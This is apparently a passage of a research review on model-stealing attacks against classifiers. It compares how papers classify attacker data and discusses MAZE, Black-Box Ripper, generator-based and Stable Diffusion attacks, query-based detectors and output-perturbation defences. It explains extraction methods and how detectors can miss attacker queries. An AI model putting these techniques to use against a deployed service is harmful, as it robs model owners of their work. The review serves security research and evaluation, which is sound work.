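*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence that relatedness matters. They gave simulated attackers part of a target's training set and filled the rest of the query budget with ImageNet pictures. When the attacker had few training images, the ImageNet pictures helped a lot, especially against the Caltech256 classifier and a classifier of indoor scenes. They suspect this is because ImageNet resembles those two datasets more closely. But they didn't vary the overlap directly, and ImageNet may have helped less against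 a classifier of 200 kinds of bird just because that task is harder to learn from other pictures.

### Removing the overlap or reporting it

According to the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues, some researchers remove the shared classes or images from the attacker's dataset, while others keep them and report the size of the overlap.

Removing shared classes makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a substitute can learn a task without seeing any examples of it. If an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier still works after the researcher has removed every cat, ship and lorry, the result can't be due to a few thousand images that happened to show the target's classes. However, closely related classes remain, and CIFAR-100 shows how much they can matter. It shares no classes with CIFAR-10 but includes buses, wolves and foxes, and in experiments by Truong and colleagues it was almost as useful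 as CIFAR-10 itself. Shafran and colleagues also found that CIFAR-100 was an exception among their unrelated datasets, which they attribute to the similarity between some of its classes and CIFAR-10's.

A researcher could also remove related classes, but would then have to decide how closely related a class must be to be removed. Removing wolves because they look like dogs seems reasonable, but removing all mammals would leave a dataset unlike anything an attacker would download.

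Removing the overlap also requires a list of the target's classes. The researcher has one, but the attacker in Knockoff Nets doesn't know what the target is for, and an attacker who did know would have no reason to discard the most useful images. The experiment therefore simulates an attacker whose public dataset happens to contain nothing relevant. This is realistic for a target that classifies retina scans but much less so for one that classifies everyday objects, so the result is better read as a lower estimate of what an attacker with public data could achieve.

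Reporting avoids these problems, and Oliynyk and colleagues point out that unintended overlap might occur in real attacks too. But a figure for the whole dataset can be misleading if the attacker sends only part of it. Suppose a share $\rho$ of a large pool is relevant to the target's task, and the attack's selection method is $w$ times as likely to pick a relevant picture as an irrelevant one. The relevant share of the queries is then about

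$$\rho' = \frac{w\rho}{w\rho + (1-\rho)}.$$

If 10% of the pool is relevant, 36% of the queries are relevant at $w = 5$ and half are at $w = 9$. Selection could also push $w$ below 1. For example, a method that picks the pictures on which the substitute's predictions are least certain might pick strange ones more often.

How far this happens in practice is unclear. Shafran and colleagues compared random queries with the selection method of Knockoff Nets, which learns during the attack which pictures to send. The method mattered less than how much of the target's training data the attacker had. This is some evidence that selection doesn't greatly change an attack, but it doesn't measure $w$. A researcher who uses ImageNet could easily measure it by counting the relevant pictures among the queries as well as in the pool, because every picture has a label.

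### The majority rule

Reporting an overlap does not settle which category the attack belongs to. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues needed one category per dataset. They classified all the disputed datasets as NPD because more than half of the images in each were NPD.

This is a sensible way to describe a dataset, since including some dogs doesn't make ImageNet a collection of CIFAR-10 pictures. But the category is also meant to show how strong the attacker's knowledge is, and the share of relevant images is a poor measure of that when the pool is very large. If 10% of a pool of 1.2 million images is relevant, the attacker has 120,000 relevant images, more than twice the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. That share is plausible, since dog breeds alone account for more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Yet an attacker with 5,000 images from CINIC-10 would count as the stronger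 of the two, because those images are PD data.

A small share of the queries can also account for most of the copy's accuracy. When Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker only 5,000 of the target's training images, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy. Truong and colleagues had released the same target with their own paper, in which an attacker limited to pictures of house numbers reached only 66.6%. If an attacker combined the 5,000 images with 45,000 house numbers, the dataset would be 90% NPD, but the other 10% would probably contribute most of the accuracy. Shafran and colleagues tested mixtures of this kind and found that, when the attacker had half of the training set, filling the rest of a 50,000-query budget with other pictures raised accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

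In *Attackers Can Do Better*, also from 2025 and by three of the review's four authors, Oliynyk and colleagues used a stricter rule. They counted an attack as requiring original or PD data if it assumed access to even a small amount of that data, including less than 5%. Under this rule, an attack using the mixture with 10% training images would require original data, although the mixture would be NPD if the majority rule applied to it.

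The two rules can be reconciled because they were written for different situations. One covers an attacker who deliberately starts from a few original images and whose attack wouldn't work without them, and the other covers a public dataset that contains relevant pictures by accident. The distinction is reasonable for a threat model, which describes what an attacker has to obtain. It is less useful for comparing scores, because a substitute learns the same from a picture whether or not the attacker meant to include it.

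*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) uses another boundary. It calls attackers "distribution-aware" if their queries share semantic content with the target's training distribution, and "knowledge-limited" if the content is disjoint. Read literally, "disjoint" allows no overlap, so an attacker with unfiltered ImageNet pictures could not be knowledge-limited against a CIFAR-10 classifier. The review classifies the same attack as NPD.

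None of these rules depends on how many relevant pictures the attacker sent. Reporting that number next to the share would show that the attacker gets very different amounts of help from 100 relevant pictures (10% of 1,000 queries) and 120,000 (10% of 1.2 million).

### Detectors of unfamiliar queries

The distinction between related and unrelated images also matters to model owners, because out-of-distribution detectors rely on it to flag unfamiliar queries. These detectors can only expose an attacker whose queries differ from those of honest customers.

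*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* builds such a detector against Knockoff Nets. The detector is a second image classifier, placed in front of the target, that labels each image as in or out of the target's distribution. The paper trains it on the target's own training images as examples of "in" and on 90,000 ImageNet images as examples of "out". It then tests the detector on other ImageNet images and on 20,000 images from OpenImages, another public dataset, and reports that it detects up to 99% of the attacker's queries.

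Class overlap makes the detector's task confusing. For the Caltech256 target, both groups of training data would include pictures of the same kinds of object. The researchers therefore also trained versions of the detector without the target's images whose classes occur in ImageNet, to reduce false alarms and to simulate datasets with no overlap. But they compared these versions on CUBS200, where only about two of the 200 species overlap, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of removal.

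The researchers note that many standard datasets have features that make them easy to identify, and they give cars in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as an example. A detector could tell the two apart by learning the typical blur and cropping of CIFAR-10 pictures instead of what they show. It would do very well in this test, because the simulated honest customers sent images from the target's own test set. Real customers use their own cameras, so the detector might flag their pictures as readily as the attacker's.

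Detection rates are also harder to interpret when the attacker's pool is mixed. Suppose 10% of the pictures are relevant to the target, and a detector flags 99% of the irrelevant pictures and 5% of the relevant ones. It flags 89.6% of the whole pool. Most of the pictures it misses are relevant ones, the kind that honest customers send, so the overall rate may make the detector seem worse at catching irrelevant pictures than it is.

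The researchers state that their detector, like others at the time, does not apply when the attacker has natural images from the target's own distribution. Oliynyk and colleagues extend this to PD data and argue that in most settings a monitor shouldn't treat such queries as suspicious, because the false alarms would harm customers. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), a paper about another defence, argues more broadly that theft is "generally inevitable" if the attacker's distribution is close enough to the target's and the budget is large enough, because the owner has to give honest customers good answers to the same sort of input.

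The category of an attack therefore matters when judging a defence. A detector that stops every NPD attack in a comparison may have no effect on a PD attack. If some of the NPD attacks used pools with many relevant pictures, it isn't clear whether a perfect detector should have stopped them.

### Does an attacker gain anything from related data?

Shafran and colleagues argue that stealing a model often saves the attacker only the cost of labelling data, because successful attacks depend on already having data from the target's distribution. Research papers usually assume that it saves the cost of collecting the data as well. If the attacker already has the data, the target is merely a "labeling oracle", and the attacker might do just as well to pay people for labels.

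To test this, they gave attackers random parts of the target's training set and compared the target's answers with the true labels. Their targets were a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model for MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the accuracy of copies trained on the target's probabilities.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Copy, 10% of the training set | Copy, 50% of the training set |
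|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 79.21% | 92.09% |
| MNLI | 83.64% | 77.85% | 81.94% |

Models trained on the true labels did about as well as copies trained on the target's labels. The target's probabilities improved accuracy by only about four points when the attacker had little data, and this advantage disappeared with more data.

One weakness of the experiment is that the attackers' images all came from the target's training set. The target's labels were probably almost identical to the true labels, so it isn't surprising that both worked equally well. Unseen images from the same distribution would be a better test. That test could still support the argument for an attacker who only wants an accurate classifier, but a labelling service wouldn't supply the target's mistakes to an attacker who wants to copy them.

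Shafran and colleagues estimate that Amazon would charge about $2,400 to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. An attack with 20 million generated queries is cheaper than this only if each query costs less than $0.00012. With 3,000 images from the dataset, the attacker could pay up to $0.80 per query before the attack cost more than the labels. They consider 3,000 images enough to steal the model, which seems optimistic, since 5,000 produced a copy with 79.21% accuracy. They accept that the calculation would be different for medical data, which is expensive to collect.

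Class overlap complicates this argument because an attacker who downloads ImageNet gets thousands of relevant pictures without having to collect them. But ImageNet also comes with labels, so an attacker who knows the target's classes could train a classifier on those pictures without querying the target. A fair test of the attack would therefore compare the copy with that classifier.

### Making unfamiliar queries useless

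Shafran and colleagues use a very simple classifier to explain why unrelated pictures work at all, even though related data matters so much. The classifier divides points $(x, y)$ into two classes along the line $y = \alpha x$. Customers only care about points with $x$ between 20 and 80, but the line continues outside that range, so an attacker can work out $\alpha$ equally well from points near $x = 90$. Suppose instead that the model uses a different line on each side of the range, each with its own slope and intercept. An attacker who doesn't know where the customers' range begins then has to estimate five numbers instead of one, and can't learn anything about $\alpha$ from the model's answers at $x = 90$.

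They then built a benchmark that behaves similarly to a real classifier. If the target's highest class probability for a query is above a threshold, the attacker gets the real answer. Otherwise, a second program returns a fake answer in the same form, usually pointing to an unrelated class. Any remaining success should come from images similar to the target's training data. Attackers with little of that data lost the most accuracy, falling close to or below what they achieved without additional queries.

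Shafran and colleagues insist that this is a way to evaluate attacks and should not be considered a defence. As a defence, it would give fake answers to some honest customers. In the table, "false alarms" are CIFAR-10 test images that received fake answers. Raising the temperature setting from 1 to 2 makes the target's probabilities less extreme.

| Threshold | False alarms, temperature 1 | Accuracy, temperature 1 | False alarms, temperature 2 | Accuracy, temperature 2 |
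|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 93.2% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 92.0% | 40.5% | 60.4% |

Whether an image counts as inside the classifier's distribution also depends heavily on the temperature setting, not only on what the image shows. With a confidence threshold of 90% and a temperature of 1, 59% of random noise images counted as inside the CIFAR-10 classifier's distribution. With a temperature of 2, only 0.00001% did.

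In the language task, the boundary was hard to find at any reasonable threshold. The target was highly confident about Wikipedia sentences and even about strings of random words, so the benchmark had a weaker effect on attackers who used them. Shafran and colleagues think this is because ordinary text shares so many words with the target's training data. If so, shared words affect text models much as shared classes affect image models, and are much harder to remove.

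### A defence that treats all queries alike

A model's owner can defend it without drawing a boundary between the attacker's data and the target's. Mazeika and colleagues point out that attackers may have little trouble getting data close to the target's. Their defence, gradient redirection, slightly changes the answer to every query, whatever the image shows. The changes are meant to make the answers worse as training data while keeping them useful to customers.

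Let $y$ be the target's list of class probabilities for a picture and $\tilde{y}$ the altered list that the customer receives. The owner chooses $\tilde{y}$ by solving

$$\max_{\tilde{y}}\; \langle G^{\mathsf{T}}\tilde{y},\, z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde{y} - y \rVert_1 \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\tilde{y}$ must still be a valid set of probabilities. The expression $G^{\mathsf{T}}\tilde{y}$ is the change that one training step on this answer would make to the substitute's parameters, and $z$ is the direction in which the owner wants to push them. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the altered answer close to the real one. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, the owner can move at most 0.1 of probability between classes. For a picture with 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", that might mean taking 0.1 from "cat" and giving it to "frog", and the top answer would still be "cat".

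The owner can't see the attacker's network, so the calculation uses a stand-in the owner trained. In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, the complete defence caused more errors in the stolen copies than the best earlier methods at most values of the limit. They tested it against both distribution-aware and knowledge-limited attackers, so the evaluation isn't limited to attackers who have only unrelated data.

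Honest customers also receive altered probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues also note that defences that alter a model's outputs to prevent stealing assume the model returns confidence scores. If a service returns only labels, the owner can mislead an attacker only by giving wrong labels, and customers who sent the same kind of picture would get wrong labels too.

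## When generated data rests on real data

Some attackers send computer-generated pictures to the target model instead of real ones, and researchers usually call these attacks "data-free". The name can be misleading, because a program that generates convincing pictures of frogs has usually learned to do so from photographs of frogs. Whether those photographs count as the attacker's data depends on the definition.

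### What "data-free" can mean

In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues found two meanings in use. Under the strict meaning, the attacker uses no real data at any stage. Under the substitute-only meaning, the attacker trains the substitute without real data but may use real data for other purposes, such as training an image generator.

Oliynyk and colleagues decide whether an attack is data-free by looking only at the data used to train the substitute model. They argue that an attacker who needs real pictures to train a generator assumes as much as one who sends such pictures to the target. But attackers who send no real pictures often use a public generator that somebody else trained on real pictures, so they rely on real data too. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore put both kinds of attack in the data-free category.

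Taken alone, the argument about training a generator supports the opposite choice, because an attack that can't work without ImageNet requires NPD data, whether the attacker sends the pictures to the target or trains a generator on them. The point about public generators explains why Oliynyk and colleagues didn't make that choice, since they would also have had to reclassify attacks that use downloaded generators. Their choice treats the two kinds of attack consistently, but readers can no longer tell from the category whether the attacker needs real pictures.

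*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, describing data-free stealing as copying a model without access to its structure, parameters or training data. That description alone would also fit an attacker who queries the target with ImageNet, but the paper adds that its attacker uses generated pictures.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) uses the term "data-free" both ways. Its overview of earlier work lists Knockoff Nets as an attack that uses data. One of its results tables marks Knockoff Nets as data-free, although the attacker in that experiment sends photographs from CIFAR-100 and trains the substitute on them.

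### Generators that learn only from the target's answers

The attack by Truong and colleagues, which reached 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries, is data-free even under the strict meaning. The main attack in *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) is too. Both attackers start with an untrained generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture $x = G(z)$.

In MAZE, the attacker sends $x$ to the target and compares the answer with the substitute's. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

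$$D(x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\,\log\frac{f_k(x)}{\hat{f}_k(x)},$$

where $f_k(x)$ and $\hat{f}_k(x)$ are the probabilities that the target and the substitute give to class $k$. It is zero when the two answers are identical. The attacker adjusts the substitute to make $D$ smaller and the generator to make it larger, so the generator keeps producing pictures that the substitute hasn't yet learned to label as the target does.

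To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how $D$ changes when a pixel changes. That depends partly on the inside of the target, which the attacker can't see. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore estimate it from additional queries, a technique called zeroth-order gradient estimation. A common version is

$$\nabla_x D \approx \frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{D(x+\epsilon u_i)-D(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i.$$

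The attacker moves the picture a small distance $\epsilon$ in $m$ random directions $u_i$ and records how much the disagreement changes each time. The picture has $d$ values, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Estimating the effect of each generator parameter directly would take far more queries, because a generator can have millions of parameters. Each direction still requires another query, which helps explain why these attacks need millions of queries.

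Kariyappa and colleagues report substitutes that reach 0.91 to 0.99 times the target's accuracy on four image datasets. But results for this attack vary a lot between papers. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues list a substitute accuracy of 89.85% after 30 million queries to a CIFAR-10 target with 92.26% accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues list 45.60% after 20 million queries to a target with 95.50% accuracy. The extra queries and the different target don't seem enough to explain the 44-point difference, so other details of the setup probably matter too.

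Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a variant, MAZE-PD, in which the attacker has a small random sample of the target's training images, for example 100. ("PD" stands for "partial data", not "problem-domain".) The attacker uses these images to steer the generator towards images that resemble the target's data. The substitutes reached 0.97 to 1.0 times the target's accuracy, and the attack needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

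For a CIFAR-10 target, 100 images are 0.2% of the training set, and they are original data under both the training-set and distribution definitions. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore describe MAZE-PD as a partial-data attack. But if the real images train only the generator, the attack is data-free under the substitute-only meaning. An attacker who has some of the target's training images would then be in the same category as one who has no images.

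### Generators that learn from real pictures first

Many attackers first train the generator on real pictures from a "proxy" dataset, which normally has different classes from the target's. The term can be confusing because some papers use "proxy data" for the pictures the attacker sends to the target, as Oliynyk and colleagues note in their 2023 survey.

Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a generator trained on CIFAR-100 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10. The generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it learned to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, couldn't tell apart from real ones. After this training, the generator makes pictures like those in CIFAR-100, and the attacker has not yet queried the target.

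The attacker then picks a class, such as "frog", and searches for random numbers $v$ that make the target confident about it:

$$\min_v \sum_k \big(f_k(G(v)) - y_k\big)^2$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The search starts with 30 candidates, keeps the best 10, and replaces the other 20 with slightly altered copies of those 10. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the target's confidence is high enough. The attacker then trains the substitute on the resulting pictures and the target's probabilities for them.

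One picture can therefore take up to $30 + 10 \times 20 = 230$ queries, even if the attacker never sends the same candidate twice. At that rate, 50,000 pictures would take up to 11.5 million queries. Bărbălău and colleagues did not try to limit the number, and Oliynyk and colleagues could only estimate it as more than 50,000.

The generated pictures don't have to look right to a person. In another experiment, the target classified ten species of monkey, and the generator was trained on photographs of cats and dogs. The search for a squirrel monkey produced a picture of a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, which the target classified as a squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence.

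Bărbălău and colleagues compared their attack with Knockoff Nets, which sent the same real pictures directly to the target. They let Knockoff Nets use as many queries as it needed. The table lists the accuracy of the substitutes, compared with 82.5% for the target.

| CIFAR-100 classes available | Real pictures sent directly | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
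| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

An attacker who trains a generator on real pictures needs the same pictures as one who sends them directly to the target, which supports the argument that both methods assume the attacker has the same data. But the results are very different, especially when the attacker has pictures from only a few classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so an attacker with six classes has about 3,000 pictures to send. A generator trained on those pictures can produce any number of new ones, and the search steers them towards the target's classes.

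Bărbălău and colleagues call their approach data-free, meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the target's training data. It is also data-free under the substitute-only meaning, because the substitute learns only from generated pictures, but not under the strict meaning. Oliynyk and colleagues list it as an NPD attack, despite their own rule. They list GAME, Xie and colleagues' 2022 generator-based attack, under both PD and NPD data. GAME's attacker has real pictures that may or may not belong to the target's problem domain, and calling the attack "data-free" would obscure that difference too.

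### With and without real pictures

Sanyal and colleagues ran the same attack with real proxy pictures and with pictures that contain no real data. For the second version, they wrote a program that draws triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles of random sizes on a plain background. They generated 50,000 pictures this way and converted them to greyscale.

Their target returns only labels, so the estimate used in MAZE wouldn't work well, because a tiny change to a picture rarely changes its label. Sanyal and colleagues calculate the generator's adjustments from the substitute instead, whose inside the attacker can see. The attack has five stages:

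1. The attacker trains a GAN on the proxy pictures or the drawn shapes.
2. The attacker sends a mixture of proxy pictures and generated ones to the target, using 50,000 queries, and trains an early substitute on the answers.
3. The early substitute helps adjust the generator so that its pictures cover all the classes.
4. The attacker trains a new substitute from scratch on generated pictures, using another 50,000 queries.
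5. The attacker alternates between adjusting the generator and training the substitute until the budget of 8 million queries runs out.

To cover all the classes, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \log \alpha_k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the average probability that the substitute gives to class $k$ over a batch of generated pictures. If every picture looks like a frog to the substitute, the sum is 0. If the ten classes are equally common, it is $-\log 10 \approx -2.3$, the lowest possible value. This step raised accuracy by about six points in a test with drawn shapes.

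If the proxy dataset contains real pictures, it is debatable whether the attack is data-free, even under the substitute-only meaning. In stage 2, the attacker sends real pictures to the target and uses them to train an early substitute. The attacker discards that substitute and trains the final one only on generated pictures, but the early one has already influenced the generator. The discriminator also keeps comparing the generator's pictures with the real ones until the end.

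The table shows the accuracy of the substitutes for CIFAR-10 targets. The ResNet-34 target was 95.59% accurate and the ResNet-18 target 93.83%. The attacks that received probabilities used 20 million queries instead of 8 million.

| Pictures used to train the generator | ResNet-34, labels | ResNet-18, labels | ResNet-34, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 85.92% | 91.24% |
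| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.53% | 83.37% | 90.88% |
| 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | 92.06% | 90.51% | 93.96% |

Real proxy pictures don't always improve on the shapes. Pictures from 40 classes did, by 2.7 to 7.6 points, perhaps because the classes are varied and their photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. Pictures from ten classes made little difference, and the shapes did slightly better in two of the three columns. House numbers and photographs of celebrities' faces also gave results within about a point of the shapes.

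The proxy data mattered much more when the target was a CIFAR-100 model with 78.52% accuracy. The substitute reached 72.83% with CIFAR-10 as the proxy and 10 million queries, but only 43.56% with drawn shapes. Someone who read only that the attack is data-free and works on a task with 100 classes could easily expect the higher score from an attacker with no real pictures.

Strictly data-free attacks that receive only labels can require an extremely large number of queries. Sanyal and colleagues compare their attack with ZSDB3KD, an earlier method that used about 4 billion queries and reached 50.18% accuracy against a similar ResNet-18 target. Their attack with drawn shapes reached 85.92% with about a five-hundredth of the queries.

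### Ready-made image generators

An attacker can also download a generator that someone else has trained. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They prompted it for a "cat photo" or a "truck photo" and listed things to avoid, such as extra limbs and blurry backgrounds. They then sent the pictures to the target. Because the generator wasn't trained on the target's outputs, the attack needed only one query per picture, 45,000 in total.

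The attacker needs to know the target's class names and choose the descriptions carefully. The researchers changed "airplane" to "plane" because "airplane" produced only aircraft in flight. "Bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they listed about 30 kinds of bird, including emus, swans and woodpeckers. They warn that such subcategories could mislead the substitute if the attacker doesn't know which ones occur in the original data.

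This attack relies indirectly on real photographs, through the training of Stable Diffusion. Oliynyk and colleagues don't discuss the model's training data, but models of this kind learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, which would include many cats and lorries. The attack is therefore not data-free in the strict sense, but Oliynyk and colleagues call it that because the attacker sends only generated pictures. In their review, they give the same label to an attack by Hondru and Ionescu, which also uses a ready-made generator.

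Their comparison of CIFAR-10 attacks lists this attack at 78.52% accuracy with 45,000 queries. (Sanyal and colleagues' CIFAR-100 target happens to have the same accuracy.) The best earlier label-only attack with generated data in the comparison, by Rosenthal and colleagues, reached 87.93% with 8 million queries, about 178 times as many. Another, by Beetham and colleagues, reached 78.72% with 20 million queries. Needing fewer queries is a real advantage, since hardly any service would let a customer send 8 million pictures unnoticed.

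This attack may need fewer than 45,000 queries. With active learning, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.51% with 10,000 queries and 78.91% with 20,000. The generated images probably limited the attack more than the number of queries did, since the same substitute reached over 95% with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The generator that Oliynyk and colleagues used could already make pictures of all ten classes, whereas the one Sanyal and colleagues used had been trained only on drawn shapes before it began to learn from the target. The older attacks therefore spent some of their millions of queries learning what Stable Diffusion had already learned from photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that Oliynyk and colleagues found a more efficient way to work without data.

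An attacker who downloads a generator, unlike one who trains it, never has to collect or store any pictures. This matters little for everyday objects, since ImageNet is also free to download, but it could matter a lot for retina scans. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their review that ready-made generators are usually specific to certain tasks. A public generator might make poor retina scans, and an attacker who wanted to train a better one would need real scans.

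In one paper, Bărbălău and colleagues trained their own generators on CIFAR-100 but used pretrained generators for the monkey classifier, including one trained on celebrities' faces. The attack with this generator reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for Knockoff Nets using the face images themselves and 77.4% for the target model.

### Real data in the substitute

Real data can also reach the substitute directly, through pre-training. The ResNet substitutes in *Attackers Can Do Better* were pre-trained on real pictures from ImageNet before they were trained on the target's answers. If pre-training counts as training, the Stable Diffusion attack isn't data-free in either of the review's senses.

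The table compares the accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-18 and a SimpleNet trained from scratch as substitutes for the ResNet-34 target that was trained from scratch. The queries were chosen at random.

| Attacker's data | Queries | SimpleNet, from scratch | ResNet-18, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50.41% | 82.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 90.45% | 95.29% |
| Generated | 1,000 | 24.39% | 66.06% |
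| Generated | 45,000 | 67.57% | 77.10% |

At 1,000 queries, the pre-trained substitute leads by 42 points with generated pictures and by 32 points with CIFAR-10. Part of this lead comes from the architecture. Still, the claim that 1,000 generated pictures are enough for 66% accuracy would mislead a reader who didn't know about the pre-training, because most of that ability may have come from ImageNet.

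Whether the target and the substitute are pre-trained also seems to matter. With 45,000 generated pictures, the SimpleNet substitute's fidelity was 68.34% for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch but only 51.01% for the pre-trained one. The pre-trained ResNet-18 substitute lost only about three points from the same change of target. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers benefit from training the substitute the way the owner trained the target. An attacker can do this only if a suitable pre-trained model is available.

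The pre-training data can even overlap with the data that trained the target. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) reports that attacks become much less effective without pre-trained substitutes. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the pre-training dataset in those experiments overlapped with the target's training data. The substitutes had therefore learned from some original data before the attack began, so the benefit of pre-training can't be separated from the benefit of having that data.

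Both comparisons by Oliynyk and colleagues list this attack under original data, so the overlap doesn't change its category. The overlap would matter if the attacker sent only unrelated pictures. Researchers would then call the attack NPD, even though the substitute had learned from some of the target's own training images. If those images came with their true labels, the substitute would have learned more from them than from the unrelated queries.

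A weaker form of this problem affects the CINIC-10 experiments. Seven ninths of CINIC-10 comes from ImageNet, so the pre-trained substitutes may already have learned from larger versions of some of the pictures the attacker later sent. An attacker with unpublished problem-domain photographs might do worse.

### Recording the data at each stage

These disagreements mostly concern what to call an attack. Researchers can avoid them by stating what data trained the generator, what pre-trained the substitute and which pictures went to the target. The table gives this information for the generator and the queries, then applies the two meanings from the review.

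| Attack | What the generator learned from | Pictures sent to the target | No real data at any stage? | No real data in training the substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues; MAZE | The target's answers | Generated | Yes | Yes |
| MAZE-PD | The target's answers and a few of its training images | Generated | No | Yes, if the images train only the generator |
| *Black-Box Ripper* | Unrelated photographs | Generated | No | Yes |
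| Sanyal and colleagues, shapes | Drawn shapes, then the substitute | Shapes and generated | Yes | Yes |
| Sanyal and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Photographs of other classes, then the substitute | Some photographs, then generated | No | Yes, if the early substitute doesn't count |
| *Attackers Can Do Better* | Large collections of captioned pictures | Generated | No | Yes, if pre-training doesn't count |

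Every attack in the last column is described as data-free or could be, although one attacker has some of the target's training images and another has only a program that draws circles. The strict meaning of the term separates those two attacks, but it groups MAZE-PD with *Black-Box Ripper*, whose attacker has only unrelated photographs. The middle columns are more useful because the owner of a retina classifier could see from them that one attack requires retina scans and another requires no pictures at all.

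An attacker can also use real data to decide how long to train the substitute. Sanyal and colleagues continue until the query budget runs out or the substitute's accuracy stops improving. If they measured that accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, they relied on real data to decide when to stop, and an attacker without such images couldn't do the same. That attacker could test the substitute on generated images instead, but in *Attackers Can Do Better* such tests made substitutes look far better than they were.

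## How the rules change which attacks can be compared

In their August 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing a new attack with earlier attacks that assume the attacker has the same knowledge, including the same type of data. Moving an attack to a different data category therefore changes which earlier attacks it should be compared with.

### The 24 groups

The review sorts attacks by three properties:

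- The attacker's data is original, PD or NPD, or the attack is data-free.
- The target returns labels, probabilities, or some form of explanation. (This last type includes gradients, which show how an output responds to small changes.)
- The substitute has the same architecture as the target or a different one.

This gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ groups. A paper that tests several situations belongs to several groups, and a paper that leaves out some of this information goes into every group it might belong to.

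The grouping doesn't depend on the number of queries or the final scores, because those are what a comparison is supposed to measure. Researchers can report them for any attack, but changing what the attacker knows can change the method itself. For example, giving real pictures to a data-free attack would defeat its purpose.

The largest group of comparable attacks comes from at most 11 of the 47 papers. These attacks use NPD data, receive only labels and train a substitute with a different architecture from the target's. Two of the 11 papers may not belong, because it is unclear whether their substitutes have the target's architecture. Even if both belong, the group contains only 55 of the 1,081 possible pairs of papers.

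Six groups are empty, and more than half have at most three papers. At least five of the six empty groups involve explanations, including all four groups that combine explanations with PD or NPD data.

Problem-domain (PD) data is the least studied type. Only 4 papers in the review's table use it, while 15 are data-free, 17 use original data and 18 use non-problem-domain (NPD) data. Some papers count under more than one type. Oliynyk and colleagues want more work on PD attacks, which they think may be the most practical against image classifiers.

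### What a shared group leaves open

Even attacks in the same group can't always be compared directly. The review requires the same test data, and both papers must also report the same score. Test data is rarely a problem in the largest group, where 10 of the 11 papers (all but Knockoff Nets) attack a CIFAR-10 classifier. Scores are more of a problem because, according to the summary table in *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al., March 2025), *Copycat CNN* reports only accuracy and ActiveThief only fidelity.

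A reader could still make a rough comparison, because accuracy and fidelity never differ by more than the target's error rate. If ActiveThief reported 85% fidelity to a target with 95% accuracy, the substitute's accuracy would be between 80% and 90%, a range wider than most differences between attacks.

The number of queries causes another difficulty. Yan and colleagues used 8,000 queries for their NPD attack, while *Copycat CNN* used 3.4 million, more than 400 times as many. Suppose two attacks use $q_1$ and $q_2$ queries and reach fidelities $F_1$ and $F_2$. The first is clearly at least as good only if

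$$q_1 \leq q_2 \quad \text{and} \quad F_1 \geq F_2.$$

If one attack uses fewer queries and the other reaches a higher fidelity, a reader can't tell from these four numbers which is better. The researchers would have to report results at several query budgets so that the reader could compare the attacks at the same number of queries.

The scheme may also not use the right properties. It separates attacks by architecture, but Oliynyk and colleagues suggest in the March paper that knowing the target's architecture is not crucial. It also leaves out pre-training, which seemed to matter a lot in their experiments.

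The scheme does not group attacks by pre-training because only 18 of the 47 papers say whether the substitute was pre-trained, and only 7 say so for the target. Separating pre-trained substitutes from those trained from scratch would make comparisons fairer, but it would create 48 groups, and 29 papers could not be placed with certainty. Separating targets in the same way as well would give 96 groups for 47 papers, leaving fewer attacks to compare within each group.

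### Attacks that move and attacks that stay

In one paper, Papernot and colleagues used two kinds of data to attack a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them on MNIST training images. They started one attack with 150 images from the MNIST test set and another with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The target had trained on neither set, so only the distribution definition puts them in different categories.

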